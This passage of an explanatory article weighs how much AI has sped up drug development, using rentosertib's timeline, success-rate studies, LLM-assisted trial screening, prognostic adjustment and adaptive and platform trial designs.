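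The reader at Asimov Press countered that if every patient in a trial for a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months later, by every available measure, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that the drug worked. That is persuasive for people who are already ill. It would even apply to a drug that reversed ageing, since doctors would soon notice if 70-year-olds regained the strength and lungs of 50-year-olds. But the effect of a drug that only slows ageing, or prevents a disease, would be less obvious, because most of the healthy people who take it would have stayed healthy for years anyway.

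Even if a drug cured people quickly, a short trial would also miss side effects that take years to appear. Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer may accept that risk, because without the drug they would die before those effects were known. A healthy 50-year-old who might take a pill against ageing for 40 years has many more healthy years to lose.

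## What has AI changed so far?

AI has made the search for some new drugs much faster, and drugs found with its help seem to get through Phase I more often than others. There is no sign yet that they spend less time in trials.

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). This disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

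### Eleven years for one drug

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About September 2019 | Insilico begins looking for a target |
| End of 2019 | It identifies TNIK |
| December 2020 | It chooses a molecule to develop |
| 22 November 2021 | First human test, a tiny dose in eight healthy volunteers |
| February 2022 | Phase I begins |
| June 2023 | Phase IIa, a small first trial in patients, begins |
| August 2024 | The last Phase IIa patient finishes |
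| 9 September 2026 | The first Phase III patient receives a dose |
| November 2028 (planned) | The last Phase III patient joins |
| December 2029 (planned) | First Phase III results |
| March 2030 (planned) | Application for approval |
| September 2030 (planned) | Approval |

The dates up to Phase I come mostly from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022). The exact day of the first human test comes from Clinical Trials Finder's *A Single Microdose Study to Evaluate the Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055*. The starting date is an estimate based on the company's statement that it reached Phase I in just under 30 months. The planned dates come from a company briefing reported in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). They fit the forecast of a lead investigator quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, who expects approval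 three to four years after Phase III starts if all goes well.

On this schedule, rentosertib will have taken 11 years, about 2.2 before the first human test and 8.8 after it. Trials and review therefore take up 80% of the total, or 78% if approval comes a year earlier than planned. The share was 59% for the typical drug that Paul and colleagues described.

Insilico saved more than three years before the first human test, even though its count includes choosing the target and Brown and colleagues' count does not. But 8.8 years is slightly longer than the 8.3-year median they found for US approvals. The comparison is rough because all of rentosertib's Phase III hospitals are in China. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, said at the briefing that AI speeds up the work before human trials, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

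Much of the delay in testing Insilico's drug had little to do with biology. Patients in Phase IIa took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 14 months because it took up to nine months to enrol them. Another 25 months passed between the last patient's final visit and the first Phase III dose, almost as long as Insilico had needed to find a target, design a drug and test it in animals. Meanwhile, the company was also running a similar Phase IIa trial in the United States.

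The planned four years from the start of Phase III to approval consist of 26 months of enrolment, 12 months to treat the last patient, one month to get the first results, three to prepare the application and six for review. The trial needs only 320 patients across 47 hospitals, so each hospital has to enrol about one every four months. If each enrolled about one every three months, as hospitals did in Phase IIa, enrolment would take 19 months instead of 26.

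### What the AI did

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software chose the target. The software combined data on gene activity in the lungs of IPF patients with maps of how proteins interact and with text from papers, grants and trial records. It then ranked proteins by how likely they were to drive the disease and filtered out those that a pill could not easily block or that other companies had already pursued. To check the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict which targets the industry took up later.

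A second program proposed molecules to fit a pocket on TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early versions blocked the protein well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team needed further rounds of design to get a usable drug.

The speed is impressive, but cancer researchers had already studied TNIK, and the software could use published structures of the protein with other molecules attached. The 30 months also leave out the years Insilico, founded in 2014, had spent building its software. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that critics made both complaints about an earlier, much-quoted demonstration of AI drug design, in which a model designed molecules against a protein called DDR1.

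The costs are even less certain. Insilico said the work up to choosing a molecule cost about $2.6 million. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another review, gives $150,000 for the same work, but warns that such figures are self-reported.

In its announcement of the Phase III trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) lists 31 molecules that it has chosen for development, 13 of which have been cleared for human trials. The company says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to get to the point of choosing a molecule, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. This is the company's own comparison, and nobody has run matched projects with and without the software.

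### Does rentosertib work?

The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a double-blind Phase IIa trial of 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo.

The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Depending on the dose, between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one side effect or other medical problem during treatment, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons patients stopped taking the drug early.

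The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. IPF normally reduces it, and existing drugs only slow the decline. The 18 patients who took the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6).

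The difference is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the 95% range for that difference between just below zero and almost 250 mL, so chance could still explain it. The team also tested three schedules, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. According to AJMC, a medical news site, the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive".

Some accounts overstate the result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 mL change as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but the change was measured from the patients' own starting level.

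The Phase III trial of rentosertib has a conventional design and will treat patients for a year, which will show whether any gain lasts. Insilico sells software that predicts trial results and says it uses this software on rentosertib. But the software cannot establish how patients' lungs will be after a year on the drug, because nobody has taken it for that long in a large trial.

### Are AI-designed drugs more likely to succeed?

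Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues published the first widely cited count of trial results for drugs from AI-focused companies in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had completed Phase II.

With so few drugs, the true success rates could be very different from the observed ones. The 95% confidence interval for Phase I runs from about 68% to 97%, all of it well above the 47% that Norstella found for the whole industry. For Phase II, the interval runs from 12% to 74%, which includes Norstella's industry figure of 28%, so the data could not show whether AI had improved Phase II success rates.

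BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis by PitchBook, which sells data to investors. The analysis gives success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, based on only 10 completed trials. These rates match the 2024 figures so closely that PitchBook may well be repeating them, and counting the two as separate evidence would be a mistake. The article also says that AI is speeding up clinical trials, but its figures cover only success rates and the time before trials begin, not how long the trials took.

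The better recent evidence is from IQVIA. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison of AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes got through Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed Phase III to analyse.

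The Phase II result is better news than it sounds. If AI had only helped weak drugs to scrape through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they didn't. Putting 75% into Norstella's figures in place of 47%, and leaving the later stages alone, raises a new drug's chance of reaching the market from 6.7% to 10.6%:

0.75 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.106

PitchBook is more optimistic and suggests that success could rise from about 8% to 18%. Reaching 18% also requires the higher Phase II rate, which depends on those four successes out of ten.

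Even the smaller gain would be valuable, but it would also send more drugs into Phase II. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 75 would go on to Phase II instead of 47, and 54 would fail there instead of 34. Discovering each of those failures requires patients and takes years.

Another reason for caution is that the group was small, because IQVIA included only programmes in which it could verify the use of AI. A Phase I success mainly means that the drug was safe enough and that its owner decided to continue, and a young company with one or two drugs has a strong incentive to continue. Many AI companies also work on proteins that other drugs already target, which makes unexpected problems less likely with or without AI. Comparing companies of similar size removes some of these differences, but not all.

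Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. AI had identified the drug's target, so the failure is a reminder that AI can also identify the wrong target.

Roland found no gain in speed. Success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before, and development as a whole took longer in 2025. AI-enabled programmes are still a small part of the industry, so industry averages are weak evidence of whether those drugs moved faster. The few individual timetables we have look ordinary. For example, Generate Biomedicines gave the first Phase III patient its AI-optimised asthma antibody in January 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists the main results as due in late 2028 or early 2029.

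### Has any of them reached patients?

No drug discovered or designed with AI had FDA approval as of 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In its two pivotal trials, about 70% of patients taking it had completely or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% of those on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date.

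It is doubtful that zasocitinib counts as the first AI drug, though journalists will probably call it that if the FDA approves it. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of machine learning and physics-based simulations, and biologists already knew the drug's target. Nimbus' head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a molecule identified in 2020.

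There is no agreed standard for what counts as an "AI drug". According to Roland, most of the AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's comparison used AI to design a molecule against a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both, as Insilico did with rentosertib. Others used it to choose which disease or group of patients a drug should treat. A success rate for "AI drugs" combines all these uses, although finding the right target is the hardest and the most likely to prevent failures in Phase II.

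AI has already helped an existing drug reach patients quickly for a new use. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA gave it emergency authorisation for that use in November and full approval in May 2022. Doctors already knew the drug's safe dose and common side effects, so it did not have to start again from Phase I. Reusing it saved far more time than a faster search for a new molecule could have, but this works only when a suitable drug already exists.

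### Can AI make the trials themselves faster?

AI can also help run trials of any drug, most obviously with enrolment. Hospital staff read medical records to decide who might qualify, and much of the important information is in doctors' free-text notes, which older software could not search reliably. A language model can read the notes and compare them with the trial's entry rules.

*Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (Unlu, Varugheese and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. The study included about 4,500 people who might qualify for a heart failure trial. For half of them, staff searched the records as usual. For the other half, a language model read the records first and staff checked its suggestions. Over the same period, staff found 20% of the AI group eligible, compared with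 13% of the other group, and 35 people in the AI group joined the trial, compared with 19.

In a randomised comparison that measured enrolment itself, almost twice as many people joined when a model helped find those who were eligible. But this was one trial in one hospital group, and few people joined. About one in 13 of the people found eligible with the model's help had joined by the end. Someone still had to reach the others, explain the trial and persuade them to take part.

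Most other studies measure an earlier step. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) describes TrialGPT, a system built by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. TrialGPT was 87% accurate at judging whether a patient met an individual entry rule, and in a small test it cut clinicians' screening time by about 43%. That saves labour, but it shortens a trial only if limited staff time was delaying enrolment.

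The evidence on choosing hospitals as trial sites is weaker. A sponsor can train a model on past trials to predict which sites will enrol the most patients, and avoid opening sites that enrol nobody. The consulting firm McKinsey, which sells this kind of work, says such models are 30% to 50% better at identifying the top sites and speed up enrolment by 10% to 15%, but it has not published a controlled comparison. A cut of 10% to 15% in IQVIA's median enrolment time of 16.3 months would save about two months.

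The most dramatic claims are about documents. Anthropic reports that its customer Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, has cut the time it takes to produce a clinical study report, the long account of a trial that goes to regulators, from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. People still have to check the draft, and ten weeks is a small part of the decade it takes to develop a drug. Rentosertib's plan has only three months between the first results and the application, so even instant paperwork could save at most three months at this stage. AI could save more weeks earlier on by drafting trial plans and ethics applications, but much of the delay there comes from waiting for other people to reply.

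### Needing fewer patients: "digital twins"

AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Regulators have accepted a modest version of this method, properly called prognostic adjustment. Companies often sell the method as "digital twins", which suggests that simulated patients replace real ones.

The aim is to remove differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug. Suppose a model trained on the records of earlier patients predicts that, without the drug, one IPF patient would lose 300 mL of lung capacity in a year and another would lose 50 mL. If the first then loses 200 mL and the second loses 50 mL, the first did 100 mL better than predicted, despite losing more, and the second did no better than predicted.

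The steps are simple:

1. Before the trial, statisticians train a model on past patients who did not get the new drug.
2. When a patient joins, the model uses their age, test results and other starting measurements to predict their outcome without the drug.
3. A computer randomly assigns the patient to the drug or a placebo, as in any other trial.
4. At the end, the statisticians compare the two groups while adjusting for each patient's prediction.

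The saving follows from the formula for the size of a trial that compares averages, such as the average change in lung capacity. For two equal groups:

Patients needed = 4(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

z₁ and z₂ mean the same as in the event formula, Δ is the difference the sponsor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' outcomes vary. If the standard deviation is 300 mL and the sponsor wants to detect a difference of 100 mL with 90% power, the trial needs about 378 patients.

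If the predictions have a correlation of r with the outcomes, they account for a share r² of the variance. That leaves a variance of σ²(1 − r²), so the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r². With a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs a quarter fewer patients, or about 284 in total.

| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Reduction in patients needed | Patients needed |
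|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 378 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 344 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 284 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 193 |

The reduction in patients depends on the square of the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, so mediocre predictions help very little. Statisticians also routinely adjust for a few measurements taken at the start of a trial, so the benefit of an AI model is only what it adds to that adjustment. If the usual adjustment achieves a correlation of 0.4 and the model raises it to 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer patients than it would with no adjustment, but only 11% fewer than with the usual one.

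*Using AI-Generated Digital Twins to Boost Clinical Trial Efficiency in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), by researchers at the drug company AbbVie and at Unlearn, which sells the method, gives an idea of what is realistic. They applied Unlearn's model to a completed Alzheimer's trial and found that its predictions had correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 with patients' outcomes, after allowing for other starting measurements. Using the model would have cut the number of patients needed by 9% to 15%. The analysis was retrospective and Unlearn has a financial interest in the result, but the estimate is modest and the arithmetic is easy to check.

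A bad model does little harm when it is used for prognostic adjustment. Patients are still randomly assigned to the drug or placebo, so poor predictions are equally poor in both groups. The sponsor loses the expected saving and may end up with a trial too small to detect the drug's benefit, but the model's errors don't make a useless drug look effective. Replacing the placebo group with predictions would be much riskier, because a model that overestimated how fast patients decline could make a drug seem to help when it doesn't.

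Regulators have accepted the method on roughly those grounds. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a formal opinion that sponsors could use Unlearn's version in Phase II and III trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a test score. The FDA's 2023 guidance on randomised trials allows sponsors to adjust for patients' starting characteristics that predict the outcome, if they specify the analysis in advance. Neither agency has agreed that simulated patients can generally replace a randomised comparison group.

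Prognostic adjustment mainly shortens enrolment. It doesn't shorten the time each patient must spend in the trial, and it helps less in event-driven trials, which still have to wait for events such as deaths or fractures.

Rentosertib's Phase III trial gives a rough idea of how much time these improvements could save together. If prognostic adjustment cut the number of patients by 15%, better choice of hospitals cut the remaining enrolment time by another 15%, and AI prepared the application instantly, enrolment would take about 19 months instead of 26. The time from the first Phase III patient to approval would fall from 48 months to 38. That would be a real gain for people with a disease that kills so quickly, but the time from the first human test to approval would still be eight years.

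### The FDA's proposed pilot

The FDA has proposed a pilot programme to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics who commented on the plan asked the agency to explain what the pilot is for and how it will work. They also wanted a governance structure with specific goals and measures of success, and suggested that the FDA consider aligning its approach with other regulators'.

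The request for measures of success is sensible, because most existing claims about AI in trials come from companies that measured whatever their product did best. A pilot could record how long trials took with and without a tool, or how often the tool changed the choice of dose. The choice of dose may matter more. Phase I takes about 1.5 of the eight clinical years in Paul and colleagues' table, so halving it would save nine months, whereas a sponsor that takes the wrong dose into Phase III can lose several years.

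The FDA's broader rules on AI are also unfinished. Its draft guidance of January 2025 asks sponsors to show that a model is reliable enough for its purpose, with stronger evidence when a mistake could do more harm. The draft doesn't apply to AI used for discovering drugs or for routine paperwork. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

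## How much time do adaptive trials save?

An adaptive trial can change course as results come in, following rules fixed in advance. If a drug works about as well as its maker hoped, planned early looks at the results typically save a few months. The savings can be larger when a drug fails or works much better than expected, when two trials are combined into one, or when several drugs share a trial.

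| Design | Delay it attacks |
|---|---|
| Planned early looks at the results | Waiting for more events when the answer is already clear |
| Changing the number of patients midway | Having to repeat a trial that was too small |
| Dropping weak doses | Enrolling patients for doses that nobody will use |
| Joining Phase II and Phase III | The gap between the two trials |
| Shifting patients towards the better treatment | Filling groups that are doing badly |
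| Platform trials, which test many drugs under one standing protocol | Setting up a new trial and a new control group for every drug |

### Looking at the results early

Statisticians can't just check a trial every few months and stop as soon as the result passes the usual 5% test. Even if a drug does nothing, the measured difference between the groups drifts up and down by luck, and each look is another chance to catch it at an extreme. With a single look, the chance of a false positive is 5%. With two evenly spaced looks it is about 8%, with three 11%, and with five 14%. (The chances don't simply add up, because each look includes the data from the one before.)

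The remedy is a "stopping boundary", a stricter standard for each early look that keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and close to the ordinary standard at the end.

We can apply them to the imaginary trial from earlier, which enrolled 500 patients a month for 16 months and needed 845 events to detect a drug that prevents a fifth of events. With three looks, the maximum rises to 858 events. We calculated the hazard ratios in the table from the standard error in the event formula.

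| Look | Events so far | Approximate month | Standard errors from zero needed to stop | Measured hazard ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 286 | 12 | 3.47 | 0.66 or lower |
| Second | 572 | 17.5 | 2.45 | 0.81 or lower |
| Final | 858 | 22 | 2.00 | 0.87 or lower |

These boundaries hardly ever stop a trial of a useless drug, so the sponsor also needs a "futility" rule for giving up. For example, it might stop the trial if patients on the drug are doing no better than those on placebo at the first look, or less than 5% better at the second. This rule would lower the trial's power from 90% to about 88%, because an effective drug sometimes does poorly early on by chance.

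| What the drug really does | Stops at first look | Stops at second look | Runs to the end | Average length | Length without early looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 27% | 23% | 15 months | 21 months |
| Prevents a fifth of events | 9% | 54% | 37% | 19 months | 22 months |
| Prevents half of events | almost always | rarely | almost never | 13 months | 25 months |

For a drug that works as hoped, two early looks at the data save about three months on average. They save six months when the drug is useless, and a year when it is much better than the sponsor assumed. These figures leave out the weeks staff need to check the data before each look.

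The second look comes after the last patient has joined, so stopping then saves time but no enrolment.

In an adaptive trial, somebody has to see the results before the trial ends. If doctors learn that a drug looks disappointing, they may stop enrolling patients, even if the early result was only bad luck. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US edition of a draft international guideline, therefore recommends that an independent committee review the early results and that the sponsor, doctors and patients not see them.

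### Changing the size or the doses

A sponsor has to choose the number of patients before it knows how much their outcomes will vary. The lung capacity trial in the previous section needs 378 patients if the standard deviation is 300 mL. If the standard deviation is actually 360 mL, the trial needs 544 patients, and with only 378 its power drops from 90% to 77%.

Statisticians can notice this midway without knowing who got the drug, since they can estimate the variation from all the patients together. If the trial enrols 15 patients a month, enrolling the extra 166 takes 11 months. This lengthens the trial, but is much quicker than failing and then spending three years enrolling 544 new patients.

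The sponsor can also plan to enlarge the trial if the drug's effect looks smaller than expected. This is riskier because somebody has to compare the groups while the trial is still running. Using ordinary statistics in the final analysis can then more than double the rate of false positives, according to E20. Anyone who knows the rule for enlarging the trial and hears the new size can also infer the drug's early results. One solution is to allow only a few possible sizes, so that the new size reveals little.

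Dropping a weak dose speeds up the rest of the trial. If 500 patients a month are divided equally between two doses and a placebo, each group gets about 167. Once the committee drops a dose, the two remaining groups get 250 each. But chance has probably helped the dose that looks best in an early analysis, so its measured effect will be too large on average unless statisticians correct for the selection. E20 also discourages sponsors from using this method instead of a proper dose-finding trial in Phase II.

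### Joining two trials into one

Combining Phase II and Phase III can remove the wait between them, as the Covid-19 vaccine makers showed. In a combined, or "seamless", trial, the sponsor writes one protocol, picks the dose partway through and continues at the same hospitals. Data from patients in the first part may count towards the final result.

*Seamless phase IIa/IIb adaptive design with the same primary endpoint* calculates the time saved by combining two smaller trials, one that tests whether a drug has any effect and one that finds the dose. The figures are planning assumptions, not measurements of real trials.

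| | Two separate trials | One combined trial |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 27 months | 20 months |
| Following patients | 9 months | 10.5 months |
| Pause between the parts | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| **Total** | **about 42 months** | **about 32 months** |

Less than half of the ten-month saving comes from the shorter pause. At the assumed enrolment rates, the separate trials would enrol roughly 340 patients and the combined one roughly 255, so most of the rest comes from needing fewer patients.

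In the separate design, the six-month pause gives managers time to decide what to do next and perhaps consult regulators, and some of that thinking is useful. E20 warns that replacing a sequence of trials with one complicated trial leaves less chance to reflect on the earlier results. A company that commits to a combined Phase II and III trial has to choose its endpoint and patients before it has seen Phase II data. If the drug then fails, a futility rule limits the cost, but the planning for the large trial is still wasted.

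### Moving patients towards the better treatment

In response-adaptive randomisation, a computer assigns patients to treatments by chance but changes the odds as results arrive, so that more patients get the treatment that seems to be working.

Assigning more patients to the treatment that is doing better is attractive for the patients, but with only two groups it usually makes the trial slower. A comparison is most precise when the groups are the same size. If three-quarters of patients get the drug and a quarter get the placebo, the trial needs a third more patients for the same precision. The method makes more sense when a trial tests several drugs, because patients who would have gone to the weak ones can help test the strong ones.

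Trials like this often use Bayesian statistics. A conventional test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the trial's. A Bayesian analysis starts with a "prior", an estimate of how likely different effects were before the trial, and updates it with each patient's result. It produces a probability, such as a 90% chance that the drug is better than the placebo. This makes it easier to decide which treatment the next patient should get, but checking the results repeatedly can still cause false positives, so statisticians have to test the decision rules in advance by simulating the trial thousands of times.

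The best-known example is I-SPY 2, a Phase II trial of drugs given before surgery for breast cancer. *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* describes its design. Doctors used tumour tests to sort patients into eight subtypes, and a computer assigned 20% of patients to the control group and favoured the most promising drugs for the rest. The endpoint was whether any invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery, which was known within months. A drug "graduated" when the Bayesian analysis gave it at least an 85% chance of beating the control treatment in a hypothetical 300-patient Phase III trial with the same endpoint. It could graduate for any of ten patient groups.

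The rule for graduating was quite generous. The trial's designer explains in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that he counted a graduation as a false positive only if nobody in the chosen group would benefit. If a drug helped only one subtype, its graduation for a wider group would therefore not count as a false positive.

Drugs that graduated from I-SPY 2 have a mixed later record. Pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy made by Merck, graduated and then succeeded in a Phase III trial of 1,174 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three usual drug targets. That trial began in 2017, and the FDA approved the drug for this use in July 2021, after its outside advisers voted to wait for longer follow-up. So even a drug that did very well in I-SPY 2 needed about four more years of testing and review.

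Another graduate was a combination of veliparib and the old chemotherapy drug carboplatin. Veliparib added nothing in a Phase III trial, where 58% of patients who got carboplatin without it had no invasive cancer left, compared with 53% of those who got both. I-SPY 2 had tested the drugs only as a pair, so its result couldn't show which one was working.

### Borrowing from earlier data

Bayesian methods can also save time by drawing on earlier results, so that a new trial needs fewer patients. This matters most when patients are scarce.

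Suppose 60 of 100 adults responded to a drug, and its maker now wants to test it in children with the same rare disease. It can enrol only two children a month. The statisticians decide to count each adult a fifth as much as a child, so the data from the 100 adults replace data from 20 children and save ten months of enrolment.

If 8 of the first 20 children respond, the children's response rate is 40%. Adding the discounted adult data raises the estimate to 50%, and adding it at full weight would raise it to 57%. If the drug does work less well in children than in adults, borrowing the adult data makes it look more effective in children than it is.

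Statisticians can plan to borrow less when the old and new results disagree, but in a small trial they can't easily tell whether a disagreement is real. Even if the true response rate in children were also 60%, a trial of 20 children would have about a 6% chance of showing 8 or fewer responses.

Comparing a new drug with an old control group can mislead in the same way. If hospital care has improved since the earlier trial, that trial's placebo patients did worse than similar patients would today, which makes the new drug look more effective than it is.

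### Testing many drugs in one trial

In a platform trial, several drugs share a control group. Testing four drugs separately with 100 patients in each group takes 800 patients, but a platform trial needs only 500. Researchers can also add drugs later without having to recruit a new set of hospitals.

Researchers mostly use simulations to compare how long platform and conventional trials take, since they have little reason to test the same drugs twice. *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials* simulated tests of four new antibiotics. Separate trials, starting six months apart, took 32 months to test all four, or 36 under a stricter standard for showing that a drug was good enough. Platform designs took 7 to 13 months less.

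A platform trial saves time for the group of drugs as a whole. Testing the first antibiotic alone took 13 months under the easier standard, whereas the fastest platform took 19 months to test all four. A company interested only in its own drug might get an answer sooner by testing it separately, which helps explain why public bodies and charities run many of the platform trials.

In the same simulation, when drugs joined the platform at different times, comparing each one with earlier control patients as well as current ones cut the total time from 22 months to 20. That is a small gain given the risk that care had changed since the earlier patients were treated.

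RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for hospital patients with Covid-19, was much faster. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes an early plan to compare four treatments with usual care and a later version that replaced one of the four. An independent committee monitored the results. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the trial randomised 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. Of these, 2,104 got the cheap steroid dexamethasone and 4,321 got usual care alone.

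On 16 June, 89 days after enrolment began, the researchers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that 22.9% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those on usual care. For patients on ventilators, *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* gives figures of 29.3% and 41.4%, or about one death prevented for every eight people treated. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit, and slightly more of them died on the drug than on usual care, though that could have been chance.

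The platform helped, because hospitals could test several drugs with one set of paperwork. But the trial was fast mainly because so many patients died so soon. The percentages work out to almost 1,600 deaths in the dexamethasone comparison, nearly twice the number of events that our imaginary trial took 22 months to collect. It also helped that doctors already knew the drug's safe dose.

The trial was open-label (doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug) and had no placebo. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists both among the trial's limitations. They matter less when the endpoint is death than when it is something like pain.

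STAMPEDE, a British-led platform trial in prostate cancer, was just as well organised but had to wait much longer for results. It opened in 2005 with five treatment groups and one control group. *Flexible trial design in practice* explains that researchers checked each treatment at three early stages, using the time until the cancer came back or got worse, and stopped enrolling men for treatments that did too little. The final test was survival. They compared each new treatment only with control patients who joined during the same period, which avoided outdated controls.

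They have since added abiraterone (which blocks the production of male hormones), radiotherapy, the diabetes drug metformin and other treatments, according to *Incorporating Biomarker Stratification into STAMPEDE*. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* reports that ten research groups had entered the trial by the end of 2021.

The early checks worked. In 2011, for example, the researchers stopped enrolling men to receive the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib because it wasn't helping enough. But according to *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, the final comparison for each original treatment needed 401 deaths in the control group, and enrolment alone lasted until early 2013. The researchers reported in 2015, nearly ten years after the trial opened, that the chemotherapy drug docetaxel extended survival. They added abiraterone in 2011 and reported its survival result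 in 2017. Adding it to a trial that was already running probably saved time, but the result still took more than five years.

*Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial* used STAMPEDE's results to simulate testing ten treatments. A platform took just under 21 years. Two ways of organising conventional trials took a cumulative total of about 56 and 85 years, or 171% and 312% longer. Patients would not have to wait that long, because different teams could run many of the conventional trials at the same time. The simulated cost savings were much smaller, since the conventional trials cost 17% and 58% more than the platform.

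### When there is little to gain

An adaptive trial can change its design only once it has some results. *Innovative trial approaches in immune-mediated inflammatory diseases* gives the example of a trial that enrols all its patients in six months and measures their outcomes after a year. By the time the first patient has a result, everyone has joined, so it is too late to change the number of patients or stop assigning new patients to one of the doses.

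Faster enrolment can therefore make an adaptive design less useful. If AI helped hospitals find patients for a three-year osteoporosis trial in six months instead of 16, the trial would finish sooner, but researchers would have even less information with which to redirect new patients.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate how well a drug works. In our example, the drug really prevents 20% of events, but the trial can stop for success at the first look only if the drug seems to prevent at least 34%. So every trial of this drug that stops for success at that point will report too large a benefit.

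Small trials are affected most. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* cites a review of 143 trials that researchers stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. The median trial had only 66 events, and the median reduction in risk was 47%. In a trial with those figures, the 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of about 14% to 67%, even before allowing for the bias. Statisticians have methods to correct for early stopping, but these can't replace the data the trial would have collected if it had continued.

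A trial that stops early also collects less evidence on side effects, and its result may discourage other researchers from collecting more. After RECOVERY's announcement, researchers stopped other trials of steroids for Covid-19, so the combined evidence still depends heavily on that one trial. The comparison with placebo ends once patients on placebo switch to the drug, as happened with the Covid-19 vaccines.

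For a drug that people will take for years, the one-year safety standard may rule out stopping the trial at the first look in our example, in month 12.

Adaptive trials also take longer to plan. Statisticians test the decision rules in simulations before the first patient joins (Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues, 2018, *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials*). If this added three months, it would cancel out the average time saved by early looks at the data when a drug works as hoped. AI could probably help, since much of the work is writing and running simulations, but regulators would still have to agree to the plan.

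### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept adaptive trials, and the new guidelines mainly set out what sponsors have to justify. One of these, E20, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which also issued the safety guideline on 100 patients. ICH members endorsed a draft for public comment in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines that ICH reported progress on in June 2026. The American Statistical Association's conference programme *Navigating ICH E20* (2026) still described it as a draft that September.

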